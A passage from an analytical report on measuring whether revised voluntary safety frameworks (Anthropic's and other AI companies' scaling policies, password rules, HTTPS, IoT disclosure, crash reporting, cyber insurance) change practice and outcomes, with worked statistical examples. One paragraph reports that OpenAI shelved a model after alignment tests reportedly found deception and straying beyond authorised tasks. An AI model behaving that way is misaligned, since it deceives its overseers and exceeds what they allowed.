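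Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Zhu's record suggests that competitors may also have influenced Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added their clauses about competitors in 2025. Meta's revision came six weeks after Anthropic's and contained far more additions than weakenings.

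Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements between companies and governments harder. His evidence includes a public exchange in which an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and quoted the commitment in bold type. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, also recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz still credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the commitment later.

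Anthropic can reply that it never hid that the commitments might change. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* reproduces a 2023 statement in which the company called them its "current best guess". This answers the charge that the policy was supposed to be permanent. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about what employees told people, because outsiders who hear that a commitment is clear and binding will not expect the company to withdraw it when it becomes a burden.

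Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard when it published version 3.0. The revision changed what the company would have to do after reaching a higher threshold, so its effect on practice could not appear until Anthropic reached that threshold.

### Did a written policy govern the decision?

The best evidence that one of these policies changed conduct comes from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company had published a plan for them in October 2024, which included software classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It now says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers "in order to comply with our ASL-3 deployment standard". The promise came before both the plan and the safeguards, as one would expect if the policy had an effect.

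This evidence is not conclusive. The explanation comes from Anthropic itself, which had commercial and reputational reasons to block help with biological weapons even without a policy. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, which could mean that the industry would have adopted them anyway or that these companies followed Anthropic's example.

The history of the security safeguards is less clear. In version 2.2, published in the same month as the activation, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one made little difference. That may well be right, but if Anthropic's security could not yet stop such employees, the revision also brought the policy into line with what the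 company could do. Outsiders would need to know how strong its defences were at the time to tell which explanation is correct.

Some of the softer goals introduced with version 3.0 have also had results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Readers can judge this claim more easily than most because the goal had a date and a test. However, Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, and it had been moderately confident of succeeding.

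OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, is harder to connect to a policy. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Those standards might include the Preparedness Framework, but they could equally be internal release rules that OpenAI has not published. The framework's thresholds mainly concern a model's capabilities, while the reported problems were deception and straying beyond authorised tasks. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model after poor test results, but it is not good evidence that the 2025 revision of the framework made it do so.

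Anthropic's decision in November 2026 is more revealing because the company had just reached the kind of threshold the February rewrite addressed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that July's models were already past the company's early warning threshold.

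Anthropic can meet this threshold in either of two ways, and the filing concerned a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4 the company gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that better hardware and better methods each normally multiply a model's effective scale by three in a year, for a total of nine. Progress at double the usual rate would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

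AI tools that made researchers twice as productive would not be enough to meet the threshold, because doubling the effort doesn't necessarily double the results. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would also not be met if other factors slowed research as much as AI tools sped it up. These refinements make the threshold harder to reach, but four months later Anthropic concluded that it had reached it.

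Under version 2.2, crossing the nearest equivalent threshold would have required Anthropic to pause unless it had stronger safeguards in place or used the escape clause. Under version 3.4, the same finding commits it to ambitious security research, central monitoring of its own AI development, and Risk Reports with outside review, and it must delay development only in the two situations involving competitors. The February revision had therefore removed what would have been the clearest written reason for a pause.

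Anthropic nonetheless slowed down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's actions as first steps towards laws it would like to see, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". On this account, the company acted first, and a written rule may follow. Anthropic had already planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

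The timing means the RSP could still have played a part. Anthropic made its formal finding about the threshold less than three weeks before the announcement, and reaching that finding may have persuaded managers that a delay was sensible. From version 3.1 onwards, the policy also states that the company may pause even when nothing in the policy requires it. But this clause does not oblige Anthropic to pause, and the company could have done so without it.

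A reader of the company's other documents would not have expected the delay either. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's share prospectus to mean that it would not slow the frontier of AI on its own. A month later, the company took at least a step towards doing so. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at important cost to itself. A six-week delay is probably too short to settle whether Mowshowitz was wrong, but it does count against the view that a company which drops a promise to pause will never pause.

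### Legal duties to explain a revision

Two sets of rules now oblige companies to explain changes to these frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess their frameworks at least once a year, attach a changelog explaining how and why each one changed, and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

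Zhu compared revisions from before and after the California law took effect. By the strict test, 60% of material changes were silent in the three earlier revisions (92 of 153) and 67% in the five later ones (160 of 239). By the lenient test, the share rose from 23% to 35%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, especially as the two groups come from partly different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revisions in both periods. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

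There was little reason to expect an improvement anyway, because California requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, while Zhu measured whether the company identified what it had changed. A company could fully explain why it made its safeguards more flexible without listing any that it had relaxed. The EU's changelog requirement comes closer to what Zhu measured, but a line such as "adjusted the update cadence" could satisfy it too.

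xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a different problem. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no changelog, post or statement explaining them, although the California law had been in force for six months. This doesn't prove a breach. The law does not define "material modification", and it applies the term to a framework as a whole, whereas Zhu applied a narrower definition to each commitment. But 24 of the 44 changes weakened, removed or relocated something, so a regulator would have good reason to ask.

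Legal duties can also lower a voluntary standard. Microsoft said it moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews to align with "regulatory obligations", and a year is the longest interval the EU code allows. The company may have wanted a single timetable for all its documents, but a rule meant to guarantee a minimum seems to have given it a reason to promise fewer reviews, when it had previously exceeded that minimum.

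Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would meet most of this requirement with almost no effort, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines since May 2025, before either set of rules applied to it, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

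Legal duties could also divide a company's commitments among several documents. Anthropic now handles its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It left its plans for independent security audits out of version 3.0 of the RSP, and the compliance document has a more general statement about security testing instead. An evaluator who compared only versions of the RSP would conclude that the company had dropped the subject. The compliance document's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders who didn't save copies can't check whether the changelog is complete.

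## Separating a revision's effect from laws, customers and software defaults

Developers often move in the direction a revision recommends for reasons mostly unrelated to it. Issuers tend to write down what the better developers already do, so some of the apparent compliance predates the revision. A revision may also follow a large breach that would have led companies to change anyway, or come out in the same year as a new law or a cheaper tool. California and the EU, for example, began regulating AI companies' safety frameworks while the companies were rewriting them. Shopify could change the password rules of thousands of shops by changing one default, regardless of NIST's guidance.

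To tell whether a revision changed what developers did, an evaluator has to compare their behavior with what they would have done without the revision. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it from the developers' own past behavior, from other developers, or from developers' responses to other advice in the same document. Each method depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

### One set of surveys, three estimates

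The numbers in this example are invented. In 2023 an industry association revises its security guide to recommend that members hire an outside firm to test their login systems. The guide already recommended daily backups, and the association leaves that advice alone. Three surveys give these results:

| Invented data | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that use outside testers | 30% | 40% | 70% |
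| Non-members that use outside testers | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Members that make daily backups | 38% | 50% | 62% |

The simplest method is to extend the trend from before the revision and compare it with what happened afterward. Members' use of outside testers grew from 30% in 2020 to 40% in 2022. At that rate it would have reached 50% in 2024, but it reached 70%, so the revision's estimated effect is 20 points. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else new affected the use of outside testers after 2022.

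Difference in differences compares developers that were exposed to the revision with developers that were not. Here the members are the exposed group:

(70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 30 − 20 = 10 points

The assumption is that both groups would have gained the same number of points without the revision. Their equal gains from 2020 to 2022 give this some support. Growth also sped up among non-members after 2022, probably because of something other than the guide, perhaps a price cut by the testing firms. The before-and-after estimate wrongly includes that faster growth in the revision's effect.

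Non-members can read the guide too. If reading it accounted for 5 of their 20 points, they would have gained only 15 without it, and the effect on members was 15 points instead of 10. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in percentage points or proportions, because the groups started at different levels. Non-members' use grew by two-thirds. If members' use had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached about 67%, leaving an effect of only 3 points.

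The remaining method compares a clause that changed with one that did not, among the same developers:

(70 − 40) − (62 − 50) = 30 − 12 = 18 points

This comparison assumes that outside influences would have raised both practices equally. It accounts well for anything that makes members more careful in general, such as a breach in the news, but not for cheaper testing, because backups cost the same as before. The German password survey allowed a rough comparison of this kind because the BSI reversed its advice on password expiry but still suggested rules on character types.

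An evaluator who knew about the price cut would trust the estimate of 10 more than the estimates of 18 or 20, but would trust it less after learning that half the non-members had a copy of the guide. Finding out such facts about the industry takes more work than calculating the estimates.

### Outside certification in the chemical industry

Researchers have used difference in differences to study a revised voluntary programme in the US chemical industry. The programme, Responsible Care, is a safety and environmental scheme run by the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association. Since 2005 it has required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) pointed out that earlier evaluations stopped at 2001, before the association restructured the scheme, and so covered only a superseded version.

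Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical plants, before and after the new requirement. Companies that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on something that influences whether a company joins but has no separate connection with its emissions. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification.

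In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities owned by 566 companies over the same years. They also found no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were.

These results isolate the effect of a revised voluntary programme better than any others discussed here, but they do not prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a study can miss a real reduction. If plants cleaned up early to prepare for their first audit, the "before" years already contain part of the effect. The studies measured emissions and accidents, so they cannot show whether plants changed nothing or made changes that didn't help. Because the two studies share an industry, a period and two authors, the second adds less evidence than an independent test would.

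The American Chemistry Council's own figures are much more favourable. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39%. These figures don't contradict the studies, because they cover a later period. But they don't compare members with non-members, and an industry-wide switch to cleaner fuel would produce the same kind of fall with or without Responsible Care.

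The finding applies best to revisions that add outside checks. The association brought in auditors to examine how companies manage safety and pollution, which resembles proposals to have outsiders assess automated-vehicle developers or AI companies. The finding suggests that certification alone may not improve results. It applies less to a specific technical recommendation, such as a 15-character minimum for passwords, where a developer either changes the setting or doesn't.

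The research design is harder to apply to frontier AI. Larger US chemical plants have to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they belong to Responsible Care, so the same data exist for members and non-members. There are few frontier AI developers, most already have a safety framework, and no law makes them all report a common measure of practice. The method would work better for password rules. For example, researchers could survey companies in Germany and Austria before the BSI's next revision and again two years later, though some Austrian companies surely read the BSI's advice too.

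### How the web became encrypted

Encrypted web connections spread quickly after official advice changed, but several other things changed at about the same time. HTTPS encrypts the connection to a website so that others on the network can't read or alter the page. In 2015 a technical group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, encouraged sites to use it. Late that year the non-profit project Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that sites need for HTTPS.

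Gerlitz and colleagues use HTTPS adoption in their password paper to show how fast developers can adopt advice once it is easy to follow. They report that HTTPS was used for about 32% of the pages Firefox users visited in 2015 and by nearly 80% of servers in 2022. As described, these figures can't be compared, because the first depends on visits, and one popular website may receive more visits than a million obscure ones. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017) kept the two kinds of measure separate in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*.

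The 80% is probably a mislabelled share of page loads too. Gerlitz and colleagues took it from a graph of Firefox data on Let's Encrypt's statistics page. Mozilla's *SSL Ratios* defines those data as the percentage of page loads over an encrypted connection. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, also gives about 80% for the connections web users make. So the rise from 32% to 80% seems sound if both numbers refer to page loads in Firefox. Gerlitz and colleagues also cite an actual server figure for 2022, which happens to be 79.8%, but they give no equivalent for 2015.

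The starting share is less certain. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts it at 39% when Let's Encrypt began, while ISRG's ten-year review puts it below 30%. Both could be right for different months, since the share was already rising, but the choice of figure greatly changes any estimate of what free certificates achieved.

Suppose the share was 32% in early 2015 and 39% at the end of the year. Encryption was then gaining 7 points a year before Let's Encrypt could have made much difference. Let's Encrypt (2017) reported nearly 58% after 19 months:

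Expected on the old trend: 39 + 7 × 19/12 ≈ 50%

Observed: about 58%

On these assumptions, the share was 8 points above the trend. If the share had been 28% in early 2015, the old trend would have been 11 points a year, the expected figure would have been about 56%, and the gap would have almost disappeared. The W3C's advice might also have caused some of the earlier growth, but two rough figures from one year are not enough to tell.

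Browser makers also pressured site owners. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users about unencrypted pages that collected passwords, and Threatpost said the warnings also contributed to the spread of HTTPS. A shop owner who ignored the W3C might still have switched to HTTPS when customers saw "Not secure" beside the shop's address. The warnings began during the same 19 months, so the trend calculation can't separate their effect from that of free certificates.

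Many site owners never decided to adopt encryption, because a hosting company can turn it on for all its customers at once. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a 2016 master's thesis, found that hosting companies drove 68% of the growth in Let's Encrypt's first year.

Researchers could estimate the effect of free certificates by comparing sites whose hosts installed them automatically with similar sites at other hosts. They can't do the same for the W3C's advice, because it addressed the whole web at once. The advice alone looks like the weakest explanation, since the web had taken 20 years to reach 40% encryption and then gained 18 points in 19 months once encryption was free and easier to install. But the advice may have encouraged the people who built the tools and the warnings, which comparing websites would not reveal. Aas, who runs ISRG, doesn't credit Let's Encrypt with all of the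 growth.

Chrome now provides a cleaner test. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome page loads rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then largely levelled off. Many of the remaining unencrypted connections were invisible to users because the site immediately redirected them to an encrypted page. These sites were often not especially hard to change, but had "simply not received attention".

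In October 2026 Google made Chrome ask all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) says that users often missed the old "Not Secure" label, which appeared only after their data had been exposed. HTTPS use had been nearly flat for five or six years, so a sudden rise would be much easier to attribute to the new default than the rise after 2015 was to any one cause.

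Even so, a researcher would need a baseline from before October 2025, when Google announced the change and contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits, expecting them to switch before it took effect. The researcher should also test sites directly instead of relying on page loads. Chrome now tries the encrypted version of every site first, and some users will turn back at the warning. Either would raise the encrypted share of page loads even if no site owner changed anything.

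### The UK turns a voluntary code into law

In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for household devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, toys and doorbells. It asked manufacturers to give security researchers a public way to report flaws. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act made this a legal duty from April 2024.

The consultancy Copper Horse has checked manufacturers' websites every year since 2018. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the share with a reporting policy:

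| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

Comparing 2023 with 2024 would credit the law with almost 12 points. But the researchers had greatly expanded their list of manufacturers in 2023, which lowered that year's figure. From 2018 to 2022 the share had grown by about 4.35 points a year, and continuing that line gives a very different answer:

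27.1 + 3 × 4.35 ≈ 40.2% in 2025

In 2022, before the law took effect, Copper Horse forecast that the 2025 figure would be slightly below 40%. The actual figure was 40.5%, which suggests that the law added almost nothing to the existing trend.

That conclusion is probably too harsh, because the researchers keep adding brands as they become popular, and only 16 of the 68 added in 2025 had a policy. Among the 423 manufacturers that stayed on the list, 183 (43%) had one. Some companies may also have prepared while the government was still planning the law, so the trend before 2024 may already include part of the law's effect.

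The details of the policies are stronger evidence that the law had an effect. The PSTI Act also requires manufacturers to state how soon they will respond to a report. The share with both a policy and some information on timing more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, then reached 28% in 2025. Several new policies mention the Act by name. Practices that the Act does not require hardly changed from 2024 to 2025. About 14% of manufacturers offered a key for encrypting reports in both years, and use of security.txt, a standard file for security contacts, stayed below 9%. This difference suggests that companies were responding to the Act's requirements, although the comparison is imperfect because secure web forms may be replacing encryption keys.

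A comparison between countries looks promising but fails badly. Copper Horse also checks the makers of popular devices at large retailers:

| Retailers | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% | +13 |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 61% | 77% | +16 |
| US | 45% | 78% | +32 |

A difference-in-differences comparison of the UK and the US can't isolate the UK law's effect, because the law was already in force by the 2024 report and the table has no figures from before it. The calculation gives 13 − 32 = −19 points, which would suggest that the law discouraged reporting policies. Manufacturers also sell the same products in many countries, so a policy page written for British customers counts in an American shop too. The researchers capped each shop's sample at 15 manufacturers, which cut Walmart's from 29 to 15, and three of the six UK retailers had reached 100% and could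 rise no further.

The effect of the original voluntary code is even harder to estimate, because Copper Horse's series began in the year the code came out. The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by 17 points in the first four years, so the code persuaded at most about one manufacturer in six, unless that share would otherwise have fallen. In 2022, almost three-quarters still had no policy.

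Panesar and colleagues expect about 43% in 2026 if the trend continues. The first duties to report flaws under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect that year, so a figure well above 43% in a similar sample would suggest that the EU law had a larger effect than the British one.

### A requirement that came and went

Customers can give developers a reason to follow voluntary guidance even when its text hasn't changed. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework describes practices for writing software with fewer security flaws. Private companies are free to ignore it, but for a time the US government would not buy software unless the supplier promised that it followed parts of the framework.

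The government acted after several serious breaches, including one in which SolarWinds software updates carried attackers' code into federal agencies. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to collect signed statements, called attestations, from software suppliers. OMB approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

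On 23 January 2026 OMB's director cancelled the requirement. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) tells each agency to set its own requirements according to its risks, though agencies may still use the form and refer to NIST's framework. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes this as the end of a government-wide mandate. A supplier may now face different demands from different agencies.

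Vought argues that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", but the memorandum contains no measurements of what suppliers did. Steve Lipner, who heads the software-security group SAFECode, counters in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the requirement wasn't especially onerous. He reasons that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework and produce the evidence as part of its normal work.

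Both accounts imply that the requirement changed little at the leading suppliers. Vought thinks it produced paperwork, and Lipner thinks those companies already met it. Any real effect should therefore have been among suppliers with weaker security, and an average across all suppliers could hide it. Counting signed forms would not reveal it either, because both kinds of supplier would have signed.

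The episode is useful to researchers because the government imposed and then lifted the requirement while NIST left its advice unchanged. If the requirement had an effect, government suppliers should have improved more than similar companies with only private customers. Since agencies can now choose whether to require the form, researchers could also compare small companies that sell to agencies keeping it with those that sell to agencies dropping it. Large companies would be less informative because they sell to many agencies.

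Suppliers may have relaxed, or stopped preparing, before the form became optional in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already retracted a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, which many in the industry took as a sign of the administration's attitude. Steady practice after January 2026 would not prove that the requirement had no effect, since a company that has already bought testing tools and trained its programmers has little reason to change its practices when the form becomes optional.

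## Testing whether changed practice made anything safer

The hardest part of a revision's effect to test is whether the changed practice prevents harm. The German surveys recorded companies dropping password expiry, for example, but not whether attackers then broke into fewer accounts. Serious harm is rare, so one year's count provides little evidence. Incidents can also appear to fall, or a real fall can go unnoticed, because reporting rules changed, the technology spread, or the developers that followed the guidance were already safer.

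### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose an industry has 100 incidents in the year before a revision and 80 in the year after. Two years rarely produce the same count even when nothing has changed, so the evaluator needs to know how much variation to expect. If incidents are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the variance of a year's count is about equal to the count itself. The variances of the two years add up, so the standard deviation of the difference is:

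√(100 + 80) ≈ 13.4

The fall of 20 is about 1.5 standard deviations. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5%, which requires a difference of more than 1.96 standard deviations.

Missing that threshold does not show that the revision failed. If it really had cut the risk by 20%, a study that began with 100 incidents would detect the fall only about a third of the time. Researchers normally plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. This raises the expected difference they need to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. With n incidents in the earlier period and a true fall of 20%, the calculation is:

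0.2n = 2.8 × √(n + 0.8n)

n = 2.8² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 353

The evaluator needs about 350 incidents before the revision and should expect about 280 in an equally long period afterwards. The number needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks.

| True fall in incidents | Incidents needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47 |
| 20% | 353 |
| 10% | 1,490 |
| 2% | 38,800 |

A fall as small as 2% is quite plausible when only some firms follow voluntary guidance, and few industries have 38,800 serious incidents to count.

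The independence assumption often fails in cybersecurity because many organisations share suppliers. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, report that Scottish health boards had seven cyber incidents in 2024 under the UK's mandatory reporting rules, and that five of them came from a data breach at one supplier. If incidents always arrived in groups of five, an evaluator would need about 350 groups, or more than 1,700 incidents, to detect the same 20% fall.

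Counting over several years captures more incidents, but it also allows more time for laws, technology and attackers to change. Researchers can also count milder events, such as minor collisions, because they are more frequent. That works only if the measures that prevent minor collisions also prevent serious ones, which isn't always true. A car that brakes harder and earlier may hit fewer pedestrians but be rear-ended more often.

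### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States has unusually detailed crash data for automated vehicles because reporting is compulsory. In June 2021 NHTSA served a crash-reporting order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A company named in the order must report whether or not it publishes a VSSA.

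NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page gives the current rules. For Level 3 to 5 systems, companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met one of several conditions, including a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a certain amount of property damage. The rules for Level 2 systems are narrower and leave out crashes that only damaged property.

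NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, did not change the order's substance. The second, in May 2023, included some changes the industry had wanted, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted. The third, which took effect on 16 June 2025, affects the counts most. It set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes of Level 3 to 5 vehicles and generally requires only one company to report each crash.

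Suppose companies filed 100 reports a year under the old rules, of which 12 were duplicates and 8 described scrapes below the new minimum. The same crashes would produce only 80 reports the next year under the new rules. An evaluator could avoid mistaking this drop for a safety improvement by removing duplicates from the older reports and applying the new minimum to them, provided they described the damage well enough.

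The order also doesn't require companies to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. A robotaxi company whose crashes rose from 10 to 40 while its mileage rose from one million to eight million would have halved its crash rate, but the federal data would show only the fourfold increase. NHTSA warns readers about this on the same page.

Crash reports also depend on what a company knows. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on when a car crashed. A manufacturer whose cars send crash data automatically may learn of many more crashes than a competitor whose cars do not. If it added this feature because of new guidance, following the guidance would have made its safety record look worse.

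Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which some companies publish themselves. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected from human drivers in the same areas. A reduction that large is detectable from few crashes, although the exact percentage remains uncertain. The researchers work for the company and had to adjust the human figures for differences in where people drive and which crashes they report, but their study at least compares rates instead of raw counts.

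Such a study compares Waymo's vehicles with human drivers, whereas a test of ADS 2.0 would compare them with what they would have been like without the guidance. Waymo was the first company to publish a VSSA, but it had started work on automated driving years before NHTSA asked for one. A developer with a mature safety programme can write about it quickly, so early publishers would probably have good safety records even if publishing had no effect.

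Neither the federal crash data nor Waymo's comparison links a company's crash rate to its VSSA. The federal data also can't cleanly test the 2017 revision, because NHTSA began collecting them almost four years later. They would be more useful for testing the guidance due to replace ADS 2.0. Companies have reported under the same rules since June 2025, so evaluators have a partial baseline, provided they can also obtain each company's mileage from before and after the new guidance.

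Evaluators would have to rely on crashes much less severe than fatal ones. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, it would take nearly 30 billion miles to record 350 deaths, and more miles if automated vehicles are safer than human drivers.

### Insurance claims and security scans

The best-known outcome figure for a voluntary cybersecurity programme comes from Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government. It covers five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and control over who can use which accounts. According to the figure, which the government has publicised, organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Insurance claims are a much closer measure of actual harm than completed checklists, but the difference could partly reflect which organisations choose to join the scheme.

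An invented example shows how strong this self-selection can be. An industry has 100 careful firms, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and 100 careless firms, each with an 8% chance. A certificate that does nothing at all attracts 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones:

Certified: (80 × 2% + 20 × 8%) ÷ 100 = 3.2%

Not certified: (20 × 2% + 80 × 8%) ÷ 100 = 6.8%

The certified firms have 53% fewer breaches, although the certificate prevented none of them.

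This alone would not explain a 92% difference. If the protections had no effect, the other organisations would have to be about 12 times as likely to claim for other reasons. That seems unlikely, so the protections probably account for some of the difference. But claims can also differ for reasons unrelated to security. Smaller British organisations can receive insurance automatically with the certificate, and a firm that never chose its policy may forget to claim on it. If the comparison includes such policies, it overstates the benefit.

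The 92% figure also compares having the protections with not having them, so it can't show whether any new edition of the scheme improved on the previous one. The scheme is well suited to testing this, because certificates last 12 months and new requirements apply from a fixed date. When the requirements changed in late April 2025, a firm that renewed in March was assessed under the old set and a similar firm that renewed in May under the new one. Insurers could compare the two groups' claims over the following ten months. Firms that renewed early to avoid the new requirements would bias the result, but they would show up as a surge of renewals just before the change.

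The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has less direct evidence for its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a voluntary list of basic protections first published in 2022. It has tracked progress partly through a free service that scans organisations' systems from the internet for known weaknesses. The scans are good evidence of practice because they don't rely on organisations' descriptions of their own security. However, they don't show how many break-ins the organisations avoided, and the service covers only organisations that asked for it. CISA also tells each organisation which weaknesses it found, so an organisation that fixes them may be responding to the scan without having read the goals.

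### Breach disclosure and incident reporting laws

A law removes some of the self-selection, because careless firms have to comply too. In 2011 Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared US states that had, at different times, started requiring firms to tell people when their data was stolen. They estimated that these laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. By the calculation above, detecting a fall that small takes around 4,000 incidents. American consumers report far more identity theft than that every year, but few other harms are so common.

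The 6% fall in identity theft could have happened without any company improving its security, because people who learn that a thief has their data can cancel a card or watch their accounts. An evaluator who saw only that fall might wrongly conclude that companies had changed their practice.

In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested the usual explanation of how these laws should improve security, which is that companies fear losing customers. In 2014 the American home-improvement chain Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. The researchers reasoned that angry customers could easily switch to Lowe's, its main competitor, if there was one nearby. They compared debit-card sales at 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with sales at 114 that did not, over 20 weeks around the disclosure.

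Stores with a nearby competitor did no worse than the others. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, so the researchers suggest the laws may be ineffective.

The study's estimates are more precise for visits than for sales. The 95% range for the effect on visits runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%, which rules out a mass boycott at the stores with competitors. The range for sales is wider, from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%, so the study could have missed a loss that any retailer would notice. It would also have missed customers who avoided both groups of stores equally, for example by putting off a new kitchen.

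There are other reasons not to dismiss the laws on this evidence. An independent journalist, Brian Krebs, broke the news before Home Depot did, so the study measures the effect of publicity more than that of a legal duty. Home Depot also warned investors about the costs of lawsuits and repairs, though not about lost sales, and those costs can also motivate a company. Hydari and colleagues cite an earlier study of a different retailer, where customers did spend less through the breached part of the business, although the effect faded.

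Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water suppliers, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks used freedom-of-information requests to collect the 2024 figures and found 103 reports, 30 of which concerned cybersecurity. By comparison, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to attacks, handled 89 incidents that it classed as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks, whose research the NCSC funded, conclude that the regulations have limited effectiveness as a reporting system.

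That seems a fair judgement, but 30 out of 89 is not a reporting rate, because the NCSC also helps organisations outside the regulations and the two counts cover different twelve-month periods. The thresholds also differ. In England, the duty to report a healthcare incident generally applies only if it causes a death or injury, or puts more than 50 patients at risk. The health department received 54 reports, 48 of which did not meet its thresholds.

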